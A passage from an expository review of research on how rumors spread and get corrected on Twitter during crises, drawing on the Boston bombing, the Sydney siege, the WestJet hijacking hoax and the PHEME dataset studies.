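Starbird and colleagues mostly describe these patterns without trying to explain all of them. The content of the rumors suggests some reasons, but three cases are too few to test them.

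The Tripathi rumor concerned the identity of Suspect 2, a question with one right answer that people expected the FBI to give eventually. The rumor had also spread widely because people believed that the police had named Tripathi, so they lost their main reason to believe it when the authorities named someone else.

The same announcement did little against the false-flag rumor. Someone who thinks the government staged an attack has no reason to accept the government's account of who carried it out. Starbird and colleagues also found that people who posted corrections criticized the speculation without engaging with those who were spreading it, so the corrections probably had little effect. The rumor had a smaller following than the other two. The researchers first regarded it as a curiosity, and Starbird said in the BBC's *How a University of Washington researcher discovered an "information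 war"* that the team "didn't want to go there". From 2016 they mapped the websites that promoted such theories after shootings and found many of the same sites involved in one event after another.

The rumor about the girl was the easiest of the three to doubt, because NBC had already reported that the child was a spectator. But people who shared it were mostly expressing grief, and few would have stopped to check. Nobody was waiting for an announcement about it, so there was no moment when most users learned that it was false. That may be why it kept spreading after the corrections stopped.

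Timing also worked against corrections in general. Starbird and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study in which half of all retweets came within an hour of the original tweet and three quarters within a day. Even an hour's delay means a correction comes after much of a tweet's spread.

### Limits of the numbers

The 44:1 ratio became the best-known result and is often contrasted with the ratio of about 1:1 for Chile. The two are not comparable, because only the Boston figure includes retweets, which made up much of the misinformation there, according to *Hold that RT*, the University of Washington's announcement of the study. Starbird and colleagues could have checked how much including retweets matters by giving a ratio for their 3,275 distinct tweets about the girl, but they published only the overall ratio, which includes copies.

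Their keyword searches may also have missed more corrections than false claims. Someone spreading the story of the girl would naturally use the words "girl" and "running", but someone replying "this is fake, stop sharing it" might use neither. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it would make the true ratios of false claims to corrections lower than the published ones.

The data also have gaps. Twitter gave the researchers at most 50 tweets per second, so they lost tweets when people were posting most. Collection stopped completely once and had two periods of repeated short outages. Because of these losses, Starbird and colleagues could not fully analyze how the Tripathi rumor ended, the part that matters most for judging the crowd. The university's announcement says the team later obtained a complete set of 20 million tweets, but the published counts come from the smaller, incomplete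 set.

The researchers found the rumors through popular hashtags, so they may have missed rumors that never became common because users quickly debunked them. A sample chosen this way can show that the crowd sometimes fails badly, but not how often.

The team hoped to use existing corrections. Jim Maddock, who did most of the computing, described a planned tool that would tell users when someone was disputing a tweet, without judging who was right. He expected it to reduce the long tail of a rumor but not necessarily to affect the first spike, which did most of the harm in the Tripathi case.

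### How much of the talk was false

Gupta and Lamba, who had studied the fake pictures of Hurricane Sandy, worked with Ponnurangam Kumaraguru to collect nearly 8 million tweets about the Boston bombing from 3.7 million accounts. Of the most widely shared content, they classified 29% as rumor or fake, about half as opinion and comment, and 20% as accurate information.

People often misquote these figures as shares of everything posted. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing, Twitter Was Full of Lies*, for example, applied the 29% to all of the millions of tweets. Starbird and colleagues counted about 117,000 false tweets across three rumors, or roughly 1% of the 10.6 million tweets. Other rumors were circulating, so the full share was higher, but most tweets about the bombing repeated none of these three. False stories were much more prominent among the tweets that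 people shared most.

Some of the fakes came from people exploiting the attack. One account posing as the marathon's official account promised a dollar to the victims for every retweet. Gupta and colleagues found 31,919 accounts created between April 15 and April 20 that tweeted about the bombing. Two months later, Twitter had suspended 6,073 of them.

They also found that many verified accounts, whose owners' identities Twitter had confirmed, passed on false content. They concluded that in the first hours a reader cannot tell whether a claim is true from the sender's verified status or follower count.

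*Broker Bots* examined 97 automated accounts that relayed content on Twitter during major events and found that none had repeated the Sandy Hook version of the girl rumor. It attributes this to the accounts' reliance on verified sources. That is plausible for this rumor, which spread mainly among ordinary users. But an automated account relaying tweets from professional reporters shortly before 3 a.m. on April 19 could easily have named Sunil Tripathi.

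### Amateurs as police

In *Digilantism*, criminologists Nhan, Huey and Broll (2017) studied the Reddit search as a form of amateur policing, with users running their own investigations alongside the official one. They sorted the top-voted comments in each thread by theme and concluded that the search neither solved the case nor gave the police significant help.

Some of the users had relevant knowledge. TCU Magazine's *Crowdsourcing Can Lead to Solving Crimes with Police* describes a Reddit user with a military background who explained the explosive devices from photos, and others who recognized details of a suspect's hat. Other people with similar knowledge could check these claims against the same photos. But only investigators and the family had information that could rule out a match between a blurry face and a particular missing student, so more amateur opinions on the resemblance added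 no evidence.

Nhan also thought some users wanted to deliver justice themselves as well as solve the crime, because they were frustrated that the police were not working fast enough. He said police prefer passive help, in which the public shares what it knows and officers investigate, partly because of the legal risk if a crowd they have encouraged identifies the wrong person.

Tapia and colleagues draw a somewhat different lesson, that emergency services lose public trust when they exclude online volunteers, who then act without guidance. To trace opinion of Reddit, they scored 39,435 tweets that mentioned the site, using a dictionary of about 1,000 words rated from negative to positive. The tweets were largely favorable at first and turned sharply negative on April 19. The method is crude, since a word like "bomb" lowers the score whatever the writer thinks of Reddit, but the change fits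 what people were saying that day.

The FBI itself had asked the public to help identify two men, and that request set off the comparison with Tripathi. The earlier request for footage went better because people sent their pictures to the police instead of publishing accusations. According to Ed Davis, Boston's police commissioner at the time, those pictures and a victim's description of Tamerlan Tsarnaev eventually led to the confrontation in Watertown.

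## 2014 to 2016: how rumors form, spread and change

Starbird and colleagues chose the three Boston rumors they studied because all three were popular and false. Such cases can't show how many rumors turn out to be true, how long people take to find out, or whether doubt about a claim survives as the claim spreads. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers studied these questions by comparing rumors from several events and by measuring more than the number of false tweets and corrections.

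### The PHEME dataset

The broadest comparison is in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, by Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016). Their dataset, named PHEME after the project that produced it, covers nine events from 2014 and 2015. Five were breaking news: the Ferguson protests, the shootings at Canada's parliament in Ottawa, a hostage siege in Sydney, the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris and the Germanwings plane crash. The other four were single stories, such as Vladimir Putin's ten-day absence from public view and a false report that the footballer Michael Essien had Ebola.

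Earlier researchers had mostly searched for rumors they already knew about. For PHEME, journalists on the team read the most retweeted tweets and marked every one that made an unverified claim. They did this after the events, once the main facts were clear. They judged 7,507 tweets and marked 2,695 (36%) as rumors.

The researchers then took a random sample of 330 threads, each made up of a rumor tweet and all of its replies. Of these, 297 were in English and 33 in German, with 4,842 tweets in total. Paid online workers labeled each reply as agreeing, disagreeing, asking for more information or just commenting. They also judged how certain the writer sounded and what evidence the writer gave. Their labels for replies are rough, since an individual worker's label matched the majority's only about 60% of the time.

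### How many rumors were true

Of the 330 threads, 159 (48%) were about a claim that proved true and 68 (21%) were about a claim that proved false. The other 103 (31%) were about claims that nobody had settled. True claims accounted for 70% of the settled threads.

Krafft and Spiro (2019), in *Keeping Rumors in Proportion*, cite the PHEME data and Caplow's wartime study of soldiers as evidence that most rumors are true or based in truth. The PHEME data support "most" only if one leaves out the unsettled threads. With those threads included, the true share would be 48% if all their claims were false and 79% if all were true.

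The way Zubiaga and colleagues selected and counted rumors also affects the result. The 330 threads cover only 140 stories, so a true story that several news outlets tweeted about counts several times. More than 90% of the threads come from the five breaking-news events, where a rumor is often an early report that the police haven't confirmed yet, and many such reports will be right. The researchers also started from popular tweets, so they missed claims that few people shared.

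The data cover only a handful of large news events, mostly in English and all on Twitter. In those events, a widely shared unverified claim was more likely to prove true than false. The 70% figure shouldn't be applied to every kind of rumor. An amateur's guess at a bomber's name, for example, is probably much less likely to be true than a news agency's early report of a second gunman.

Still, enough rumors are true to make suppressing them a problem. Krafft and Spiro argue that a system that blocks all unverified claims will block true ones too, and that nobody can block only the false ones while the evidence is missing. They suggest aiming instead for the share of people who believe a rumor to match the probability that it is true. If an informed person would put the odds at 50:50, more sharing may be fine when 20% of people believe the rumor, but less would be better when 80% do. This target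 works only when somebody can reasonably estimate the odds, which is hard in the first hour after an attack.

### How long rumors took to settle

Zubiaga and colleagues also asked the journalists to find the tweet that settled each claim. The journalists found one for only 129 of the 227 settled threads. In those threads, the median true rumor took about 2 hours to settle and the median false one more than 14 hours. The 129 threads belong to about 41 stories, so a few slow cases could have a large effect on the medians.

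Zubiaga and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of proving a negative. Some false rumors also can't be settled until the event ends. During the 16-hour Sydney siege, people claimed the gunman was carrying explosives, and police couldn't check his backpack until the siege was over.

Most true rumors in the data were settled within five hours, while many false ones were still unresolved after ten. If this gap is real, the claims still unverified late in an event should include a larger share of false ones than the claims that circulated at the start.

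### Before and after the answer

Before a rumor was confirmed or debunked, users tended to support it whether it later proved true or false. Support was slightly stronger for rumors that proved true, but the difference was too small to help much in telling true rumors from false ones. Supporting tweets outnumbered denials even though Zubiaga and colleagues counted requests for more information as denials. Denials outnumbered support only for false rumors that had already been debunked. The exact size of these differences is unclear because the published formula for support can't produce the negative values that the researchers report.

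Retweets followed a similar pattern. Tweets supporting an unsettled rumor got by far the most retweets, mostly within 20 minutes, and denials got the fewest. Users in these events were good at repeating debunkings but poor at producing them. None of the tweets that opened a thread denied a false rumor before someone had settled it.

Zubiaga and colleagues ranked accounts by the ratio of their followers to the accounts they followed, to see how news organizations behaved. News organizations owned 38 of the top 42 accounts. Accounts with high ratios tended to support rumors, sound certain and cite an outside source, both before and after the rumor was settled. Accounts with low ratios were more likely to deny rumors, including true ones. Although news organizations usually gave a source, they were therefore not a reliable guide to which rumors were true.

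The presence of evidence didn't help much in telling true rumors from false ones either. While rumors were unsettled, a median of 89% of the tweets about false ones offered evidence, compared with 85% for true ones. Evidence could be a link, a photo or a quotation, and it only had to relate to the claim.

### Rumor signatures

A single ratio of false tweets to corrections leaves out most of what happens to a rumor, so Maddock and colleagues described four of the Boston rumors by several measures, which they called a signature. They tracked the number of each kind of tweet over time, which websites people linked to and when, how varied the wording was, and where the tweets came from. The location data were almost useless because fewer than 1% of the tweets had coordinates.

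To measure how varied the wording of each rumor was, the researchers drew 100 distinct tweets at random, counted the different words and averaged the count over 100 draws. The rumors about the girl who died running and the woman who died before a marriage proposal averaged about 360 to 370 different words, compared with 503 for the Navy SEALs rumor and 555 for the rumor about Sunil Tripathi. People were mostly copying a story in the first two rumors, while in the others they were adding arguments and details.

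Maddock and colleagues proposed three types of rumor on this basis:

- An **internet meme**, such as the two stories about dead runners, starts as a flat statement, grows when somebody adds a photo and changes little.
- A **conspiracy theory**, such as the Navy SEALs rumor, consists mostly of speculation. It returns in waves as people link to new videos and articles.
- A **collective sensemaking** rumor, such as the one about Tripathi, starts as speculation about a real question and later hardens into a statement of fact.

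Maddock and colleagues acknowledge that, with four rumors, the last two types have one example each. Still, the types help explain why findings conflict. Kwon and colleagues had earlier reported that false rumors spike repeatedly while true ones don't, but of the four false Boston rumors, only the conspiracy theory clearly fit that pattern.

Corrections had more varied wording than false tweets in all four rumors. For the rumor that a girl had died running, the counts were 414 words for corrections and 260 for false tweets. People wrote their own corrections (one pointed out that runners must be 18) but mostly copied the false story.

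The timeline also helps explain how the Tripathi rumor ended. Corrections first nearly matched the false tweets in number at 5:21 a.m., as users quoted NBC's statement that Tripathi was not a suspect. They overtook them at 6:48, as users shared the Associated Press report naming Tsarnaev. Both times, users were mainly passing on what journalists had found.

### Counting the people exposed

These measures all count tweets, so they don't show how many people saw a rumor. *How Information Snowballs* (Arif, Shanahan and colleagues, 2016) tries to estimate this for the Sydney siege. On December 15, 2014, a gunman took 18 people hostage in a café, and two hostages and the gunman died. The researchers collected 5.4 million tweets and studied three rumors. One was that federal police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a mostly Muslim suburb. Another, which was true, was that the radio host Ray Hadley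 had spoken to a hostage. The third was the rumor about explosives.

They defined a rumor's exposure in a given minute as the total number of followers of everyone who tweeted about it in that minute. If three accounts with 100, 500 and 10,000 followers post about a rumor in the same minute, its exposure for that minute is 10,600. They calculated exposure the same way for all copies of a particular tweet.

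This is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Many followers never see a given tweet, and someone who follows all three accounts is counted three times, but people also find tweets through search or on other websites.

Even so, a tweet's exposure often did not match the number of times it was copied. Sky News Australia, with 146,022 followers, reported the Lakemba raids as fact at 11:48 a.m., and other users copied its tweet about 137 times. At 12:50 p.m. the Australian Federal Police denied the raids from an account with only 2,569 followers. Users with almost 1.9 million followers in total copied that tweet about 480 times. Within a minute, denials rose from 3 to 62 per minute. Eleven minutes later an account with 105,106 followers repeated the police denial, and users copied that tweet only six times.

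Arif and colleagues sorted tweets by whether their exposure and number of copies were above or below the average for the rumor. They called a tweet with high exposure and many copies a giant, and one that started small but spread widely a snowball. A tweet from a large account that few people copied was a fizzle, and a tweet from a small account that few people copied was babble. A fizzle might still matter if it contains a correction, because people who read it may decide not to repeat the rumor. Researchers can't see this in Twitter data because a person who decides not to tweet leaves no record.

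### How people express doubt

Expressed uncertainty means words that mark a message's claim as doubtful or unconfirmed. In *Could This Be True?*, Starbird, Spiro and colleagues (2016) studied expressed uncertainty in six rumors, three from Boston and three from Sydney. Three people read every distinct tweet and labeled its stance and whether it expressed uncertainty. The researchers then sorted the uncertain tweets into two broad categories, which can overlap.

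Shielding protects the writer if the claim turns out to be false. Some writers attribute the claim to a named source ("Boston Police said"), to an unnamed one ("reports state") or to nobody in particular ("apparently"). Others mark the claim as uncertain, either personally ("I think") or impersonally ("possibly", "unconfirmed").

Milling is an older sociological term for the talk through which people in a crisis work out what has happened. It includes building or doubting a theory, asking an open question, challenging a source, remarking that nobody knows, and expressing disbelief, hope or fear. Many people did this by asking leading questions, which let them spread an accusation without quite making it. For example, some asked whether Tripathi was one of the bombers while linking to his photo. About a third of all uncertain tweets were leading questions.

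| Rumor | Tweets | Denials | Expressed uncertainty | Uncertainty early on, then later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage proposal (false) | 3,146 | 16% | 2% | Low throughout |
| Navy SEALs (false) | 3,568 | 4% | 43% | 73%, then 14% |
| Sunil Tripathi (false) | 27,934 | 16% | 12% | 72%, then 13% |
| Hadley and the hostage (true) | 2,679 | 1% | 23% | About 20% at its peak |
| Lakemba raids (false) | 1,338 | 61% | 11% | Not reported |
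| Explosives in the café (false) | 2,583 | 3% | 23% | 61%, then 10% |

In most of the rumors, uncertainty appeared before denials. Before the false claim about the police scanner, 529 of 780 tweets about Tripathi expressed uncertainty and only 18 were denials. (That is 68%, slightly less than the 72% that Starbird and colleagues report elsewhere.) Starbird and colleagues suggest that software could detect rumors earlier by looking for expressions of uncertainty than by looking for corrections. But uncertainty only helps identify a claim as unverified and doesn't show that it is false. In the Hadley rumor, users had good reason to doubt a radio host known for seeking attention, but the claim was true.

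In three rumors, the uncertainty mostly disappeared as the claim spread. In the rumor about explosives, a journalist tweeted at 11:04 a.m. that a witness had seen a man with a backpack and possibly a gun. Twenty minutes later, a news account said the backpack was "likely a bomb". By 1:39 p.m., the Russian outlet Sputnik was citing reports of "suicide belts". Most tweets in the next wave had no hedge.

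This resembles the leveling that Allport and Postman saw in their laboratory, but the figures don't show individuals dropping a "possibly" as they passed a claim on. A retweet keeps the original wording, including any hedge. In the Tripathi case, a new and confident claim about the scanner replaced the earlier speculation, and far more people repeated it. There were 780 tweets in the seven hours before the scanner claim and about 27,000 after it, so the early uncertainty was visible only to a small audience.

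Three other problems limit the result. First, Starbird and colleagues counted attribution as uncertainty. Writing that the police have named someone protects the writer, but probably makes readers more confident in the claim. In the Hadley rumor, 70% of the uncertain tweets simply named a source. A television station's tweet about Lakemba stated the raids as fact, but it also counted as uncertain because it said nobody knew whether they were connected to the siege.

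Second, the measured amount of uncertainty depends heavily on who labels the tweets. In *Expressed Uncertainty and Denials as Signals of Online Rumoring*, Starbird, Spiro and colleagues (2015) labeled 234 tweets about the Hadley rumor in Sydney as uncertain, and 6 about the Lakemba rumor there. A year later, the same team labeled 608 and 143 as uncertain in almost the same tweets.

Third, Zubiaga and colleagues found almost no change in certainty over a rumor's life. In false rumors, a median of 62% of tweets expressed certainty before the rumor was resolved and 56% did afterward, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be compatible with the Tripathi case, where uncertainty vanished almost four hours before the official confirmation, so the period before resolution includes both doubtful and confident phases. The PHEME dataset also starts from popular tweets, so it would miss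 much of a rumor's quiet beginning.

There is good evidence that people expressed doubt early about three false rumors in two English-speaking cities, but early doubt was absent from at least one other, the marriage proposal. It seems to be typical of rumors in which people are trying to answer a question, and not of sad stories they share out of sympathy.

### Conditions that help a rumor spread

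*10 Factors That Shape a Rumor's Capacity for Online Virality* (Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues, 2022) is the University of Washington team's checklist for predicting which rumors will spread. The team wrote it for officials and analysts preparing for the 2022 US midterm elections. In an undated slide presentation, *Returning to Rumoring*, Starbird restated the factors for crises in general and rated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill on each.

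| Factor | Why it helps a rumor spread | Rating for the oil spill |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | People look for explanations when facts are missing or changing | Extremely high |
| Low trust in official sources | People turn to one another instead | High |
| Significance | The claim would affect their lives | Extremely high |
| Familiarity | It resembles stories they have heard before | Medium |
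| Compelling evidence | A photo, video or first-person account seems to support it | High |
| Emotion | It provokes anger, fear or laughter | Very high |
| Novelty | Sharing something new earns attention | High |
| Ease of participation | People can add their own evidence or theories | High |
| Position in the network | Accounts with large audiences pick it up | Increasing |
| Manipulation | Fake or automated accounts push it | Medium |

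The factors don't include whether the rumor is true, so an analyst can use the list early to decide which claims need attention first. A rumor that is likely to fade may be best left alone, since a public denial could draw attention to it.

Starbird and colleagues argue that the most successful rumors are both familiar and novel, such as a familiar story about discarded ballots set in a new location. They support the role of novelty with a 2018 study by Vosoughi and colleagues, which found that false news spread faster and further on Twitter than true news. In PHEME, by contrast, unsettled rumors that later proved true got more retweets than those that proved false. Vosoughi and colleagues studied stories that fact-checkers had investigated, which are a different mix from the early reports in breaking news.

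The framework is plausible, and most of its factors have research behind them, but nobody has shown that it predicts which rumors spread. It doesn't weight its factors, so it can't be used to predict whether a very emotional rumor with weak evidence will spread further than a dull one with a good photo. Its worked examples are events already known to have produced many rumors. The team gives the oil spill no low ratings, and its essay *Rumors Have Rules* says that COVID-19 met the conditions on every factor. A proper test would rate a set of new rumors in their first hour, including many that end up not spreading, and then compare the ratings with how far each one spread. In *Rumors Have Rules*, the team said it planned to evaluate training based on the framework for the 2024 elections.

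## 2016 to 2023: who corrects a rumor, and when correction fails

How long a false rumor lasts depends partly on who corrects it. By the mid-2010s, the evidence on how well Twitter users did this was mixed. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017), a survey of the field, reported that most studies credited them with debunking false claims, if sometimes slowly. It also cited a 2014 study that found them poor at telling truth from hoaxes. From 2016, researchers began to study who corrected rumors and how they decided what to do.

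### Officials

Andrews, Fichet and colleagues (2016), in *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians*, studied two false rumors that an official Twitter account had denied. One was that police were carrying out raids in Lakemba during the 2014 Sydney siege. It may have started because 20 police officers had taken a scheduled tour of the Lakemba mosque as part of their induction. The first tweet about raids, at 11:29 a.m., credited the radio host Ray Hadley. Over the next two and a half hours, people posted 1,279 tweets about the rumor, of which 493 affirmed it and 736 denied it. About 65% of the affirming tweets were retweets of five posts, three of them from television news accounts.

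The Australian Federal Police denied the raids at 12:50 p.m., and 412 of the 736 denials were retweets of that post. The rumor's main spread was already over by then, with affirming tweets running at fewer than four a minute for the previous 15 minutes. Mo Taha, a reporter for Australia's ABC, had tweeted at 12:19 that police and community sources knew of no raids. Affirming tweets began to decline two minutes later, and his tweet accounted for 69% of the denials in the half hour before the police spoke. Andrews and colleagues suggest that the police denial kept the rumor from returning, since affirming tweets never again rose above two a minute. They acknowledge that tweet counts can't establish cause.

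The other rumor was that a plane had been hijacked. On January 10, 2015, a flight-tracking website showed WestJet flight 2514, from Vancouver to Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, sending transponder code 7500, which signals a hijacking. Nobody had hijacked the plane, and the site's ground equipment had probably garbled the code. A Twitter user posted a screenshot at 4:13 p.m. Five minutes later the tracking site Flightradar24 told its roughly 180,000 followers that the code meant a hijacking, but that this was unconfirmed and could be a mistake. By 4:45 people were posting about 400 tweets a minute affirming the rumor. In one popular version, three people were in the cockpit and the Mexican air force was responding.

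At 4:53 WestJet posted two tweets within a minute of each other. One reported that air traffic control had confirmed a normal code, and the other that the flight was behaving normally. Denials rose from fewer than 10 a minute at 4:45 to more than 500 a minute at 4:55, while affirming tweets fell and did not recover. This is better evidence than Lakemba that an official denial can stop a rumor, because WestJet stepped in near the rumor's peak. But affirming tweets seem to have started falling shortly after 4:45, so the rumor may have begun to fade a little before the airline tweeted.

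WestJet nearly missed the rumor that one of its planes had been hijacked. Nobody on the social media team was on duty that Saturday evening, and an employee named Darren happened to notice the rumor at home about 20 minutes after it began. The airline had a plan for a hijacking but none for a rumor of one. Staff could not contact the crew because the plane was in its final descent, so they had to choose between posting a correction they had almost confirmed and waiting five minutes to be sure. They decided to post it. If there had been a hijacker on board, the most authoritative source would have issued a false correction. Afterward WestJet wrote 100 tweets for various emergencies and had executives approve them in advance, so that staff would not need a manager's permission.

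Andrews and colleagues chose these two rumors partly because official accounts had corrected them quickly and strongly. They had labeled 15 rumors by then, and they call WestJet's response by far the fastest and most effective of the 13 crisis rumors they had studied. So the two cases show how well an official denial can work at its best, and are weak evidence of how well one usually works. In both cases, as with Con Edison during Hurricane Sandy, the organization was denying a rumor about its own operations that it could check in a few minutes.

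The harm from official silence is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how the same rumor would have spread if officials had spoken earlier. Andrews and colleagues cite the 2013 derailment of a freight train at Wetteren in Belgium, which released toxic acrylonitrile. Officials held back because they considered nothing certain enough to publish, and in the absence of official information, people online spread alarming and often wrong accounts. In Lakemba, 80 minutes passed between the first tweet and the police denial, and nearly all the affirming tweets fell in that period.

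Starbird, one of the researchers, thinks even a 20-minute delay can turn an incident into a different kind of crisis. In the University of Washington's *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016), she also notes that the person running an organization's account is often not the person who decides what it says. This suggests that much of the delay comes from getting approval, a problem WestJet's 100 tweets were meant to fix.

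### Journalists

Journalists helped spread the Lakemba rumor and helped end it. Among the television and broadcaster accounts that drove it, Andrews and colleagues found a later correction from only one, 9 News Sydney. That left much of the correcting to journalists who hadn't made the mistake, such as Taha.

Starbird, Dailey and colleagues (2018), in *Engage Early, Correct More*, compared how journalists and other Twitter users responded to five false rumors, from crises that included the Sydney siege and the November 2015 attacks in Paris. Journalists joined in earlier, both in spreading the rumors and in correcting them. They also wrote more original tweets and were retweeted more. They were more likely to deny a rumor, but they also often gave it its first large audience.

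The result depends on who counts as a journalist. In *Detecting Journalism in the Age of Social Media* (Zeng, Dailey and colleagues, 2019), two coders read each account's profile, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers confirmed cases through bylines, LinkedIn pages and personal websites. They identified 1,535 journalists and 11,079 other accounts. Student reporters, former journalists and news organizations counted as journalists, but accounts that called themselves news only because they retweeted news stories did not. This definition is reasonable, but it puts many "breaking news" accounts among the non-journalists. In the WestJet case, those accounts and flight trackers wrote the five most retweeted posts affirming the rumor, and many readers probably took them for news outlets. Readers who follow both journalists and these accounts are likely to get a worse record from "the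 news" than the journalists in this study had.

*You Are Fake News! Factors Impacting Journalists' Debunking Behaviors on Social Media* (2021), a survey of more than 400 US journalists, found low levels of debunking, which suggests that most journalists rarely correct false information. This doesn't conflict with the 2018 result, which covers only journalists who had already tweeted about a rumor, while the survey also includes those who never do.

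Newsrooms face a problem similar to the one officials face. *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (Silverman, 2015) found that many news sites repeated unverified claims, while more careful newsrooms tended to say nothing until they knew the answer. Staying quiet keeps a newsroom from publishing errors, but people who search for the claim in the meantime will find mainly the sites that repeated it.

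People also share corrections less than they share the original claims. Four accounts in the Tweet-dashians study first affirmed a rumor and then corrected themselves:

| Account | Rumor | Retweets of its claim | Retweets of its correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 News Sydney | Lakemba raids | 62 | 32 |
| PzFeed | WestJet hijacking | 1,906 | 385 |
| airlivenet | WestJet hijacking | 686 | 316 |
| Flightradar24 | WestJet hijacking | 554 | 207 |

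Andrews and colleagues say in summary that corrections got about half as many retweets as the claims. The four accounts' corrections did worse, with 940 retweets in total against 3,208 for their claims, or about 29%. The true gap may be larger, because data collection started 20 minutes into the WestJet rumor. But by the time these accounts corrected themselves, users could already retweet a better source, the airline or the police, so a low count for PzFeed's correction doesn't mean that few people saw a correction.

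### Ordinary users

Most denials of both rumors were copies of something a journalist or an official had written. Ordinary users decided whether to pass the denials on and what to do about any false posts they had already made.

Starbird and her colleague Emma Spiro originally hoped that software could detect false rumors from the crowd's challenges to them. Starbird (2016) described this hope in a talk, *Unpacking the Self-Correcting Crowd*, along with a new study of why people correct each other. That study, which Ahmer Arif led and the team published in 2017, combined tweets from two crises with interviews of 15 people who had posted some of them. Whether and how people corrected a rumor depended on who they thought was reading, what they thought those readers did with the information, and whose job they thought it was to check a claim.

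Someone who has posted a false claim can delete it, post a correction, do both or do nothing. Deleting a tweet also removes retweets made with Twitter's button, but people who have already read the claim don't learn that it was wrong. A correction can tell them if they see it, but the original stays up and others can keep sharing it. The Sky News broadcaster whose Lakemba tweet got 54 retweets later deleted it, while 9 News Sydney posted a correction.

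Whether people correct or delete a false tweet can depend on who they think will read it. Someone who pictures a few dozen friends following in real time has reason to think that a correction will reach the same people. Someone who pictures strangers arriving through search has more reason to delete the tweet. Someone who assumes that nobody reads their tweets, or that everyone has already heard the truth from television, may see no point in either.

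These reasons are a problem for the sensor idea and for the warnings that the Chile researchers proposed in 2010. If people stay silent because they think their audience is small or that checking is a journalist's job, software can infer little from a lack of corrections about whether the claim is true. People will probably post more corrections in communities where they feel responsible for each other, whatever the rumor.

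Ordinary people also get corrections from sources that a count of tweets misses. The American Press Institute's *How false information spreads and gets corrected on Twitter* surveyed people who use Twitter for news and asked those who had come across a false tweet how they found out it was false. The most common answer, at 62%, was a source outside Twitter, and 59% had seen a tweet alerting them to the problem. Of the users surveyed, 16% said they had posted or retweeted something they later learned was false. This is a minimum, because some people never learn that what they shared was false.

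*Power of the Crowd* reports experiments in Germany, Italy and the UK on whether corrections from other users change minds, with more than 170,000 observations on topics such as COVID, climate change and 5G. Corrections made false news seem less accurate, but mistaken corrections also made true news seem less accurate. The experiments point to a recency effect, in which people lean toward whatever they read last instead of weighing the two messages. These were mostly long-running topics on which evidence was already available. During an attack, when nobody has the evidence yet and many early claims turn out to be true, users who rush to deny everything could do real damage. This matters more now that AI assistants and X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate notes on posts, do some of the correcting.

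### Old posts that outlive their updates

People can keep spreading a source's earlier version of a story even after the source promptly corrects it. *Self-correcting mechanisms and echo effects in social media* (Jong and Dückers, 2016) found this in a Dutch case. On the evening of January 29, 2015, three weeks after the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris, an armed man got into the building of the national broadcaster NOS in Hilversum. He took a security guard hostage and demanded airtime on the eight o'clock news, according to *Man met wapen eist zendtijd. Journaal gaat niet door* (van de Wijngaert, 2015). About 1.5 million viewers wondered whether another terrorist attack was under way, until armed police arrested him.

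Jong and Dückers analyzed 58,931 tweets from the following six hours. People kept sharing a source's older tweets after the source had posted newer facts, which the researchers call an echo effect. The older tweets may have been accurate when they were posted. For example, a report that a gunman is still inside the building is true at 8:15 and false after the arrest, but a user who sees it at 8:45 may retweet it as current news. The source's update reaches its own followers, while retweets of the old tweet keep reaching other people's followers.

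An outdated post is a different failure from the rumors in Lakemba and Boston, which had never been true. It can happen without anyone making a mistake, and a fact-checker who compared the old post with what was known at the time would find nothing to correct. The remedy also differs, because readers need to know when a report was made more than who made it. In the American Press Institute survey, 43% of those who had seen a false tweet learned of the error from a later tweet by the same source. The rest either found out some other way or had only the old version from that source. If people also lean toward what they read last, as in *Power of the Crowd*, an old post that resurfaces after the update could undo the update's effect. This is plausible but untested.

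Jong and Dückers also traced two rumors in the Dutch case to jokes that people had taken literally. People usually write jokes for readers who will recognize them as jokes, but a retweet can reach people who won't.

### Facts and frames

In all of these cases, someone eventually supplied a fact that answered the question. That doesn't always stop a rumor. Maddock and Starbird (2015) cite a Facebook study by Friggeri and colleagues in which large rumors kept spreading after people posted links to the fact-checking site Snopes in the comments. Many people who reshared the rumors may never have opened the comments, so the study doesn't show that they read the corrections and rejected them.

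Starbird later came to think that how people interpret what they see is part of the explanation. In a 2026 keynote looking back on 15 years of research, she said that people are "also misled through faulty frames", not only by bad facts or false evidence (reported in Pistorius, 2026, *From online rumors to participatory disinformation*). A frame is the interpretation people bring to an event, and it affects which details they notice and what they take those details to mean.

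*Rumors Have Rules* uses an old example to show how this works without any false evidence. In 1954, Seattle-area residents heard that something was damaging windshields, so they inspected their own. They found dings they had previously overlooked and told others, who checked their cars and found the same. The dings were real, but people wrongly believed that they were new and had a common cause.

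Lakemba may be a similar case. If the mosque tour was the source of the rumor, there really were police officers in the neighborhood. The gunman in the café had asked for an ISIS flag, and people who had concluded that the siege was Islamist terrorism took a police presence in a mostly Muslim suburb to be a raid. A plain denial from the police was enough because the frame had led to only one specific claim, which the police could say was false.

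In the Boston false-flag rumor, the belief that the government was involved kept leading people to new claims about who the men with backpacks worked for. Each correction could refute one identification without changing that belief.

So far this is an interpretation of past cases. A study could test it by correcting the same rumor in two ways. One group would see a simple denial, and the other would see a denial with an explanation of what people had seen, such as the mosque tour. If frames matter as much as Starbird thinks, the denial with an explanation should work better, especially among people who already have a story in mind.

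### Disinformation that many people build

The early crisis informatics studies mostly describe honest error. People want to know what happened, so they pool the information they have, and some of it is wrong. In these accounts, a few people deceive deliberately, as with the fake storm posts during Hurricane Sandy, and the crowd spreads their claims by mistake.

Starbird's later work describes what she calls participatory disinformation, in which prominent figures and ordinary people build a misleading story together. In *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (2019), Starbird, Arif and Wilson argue that researchers had focused too much on automated accounts and paid trolls, and that organized campaigns work through online crowds. They write that it is very hard to tell an orchestrated operation from the spontaneous behavior of a crowd, because some participants intend to deceive while others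 sincerely believe what they are sharing.

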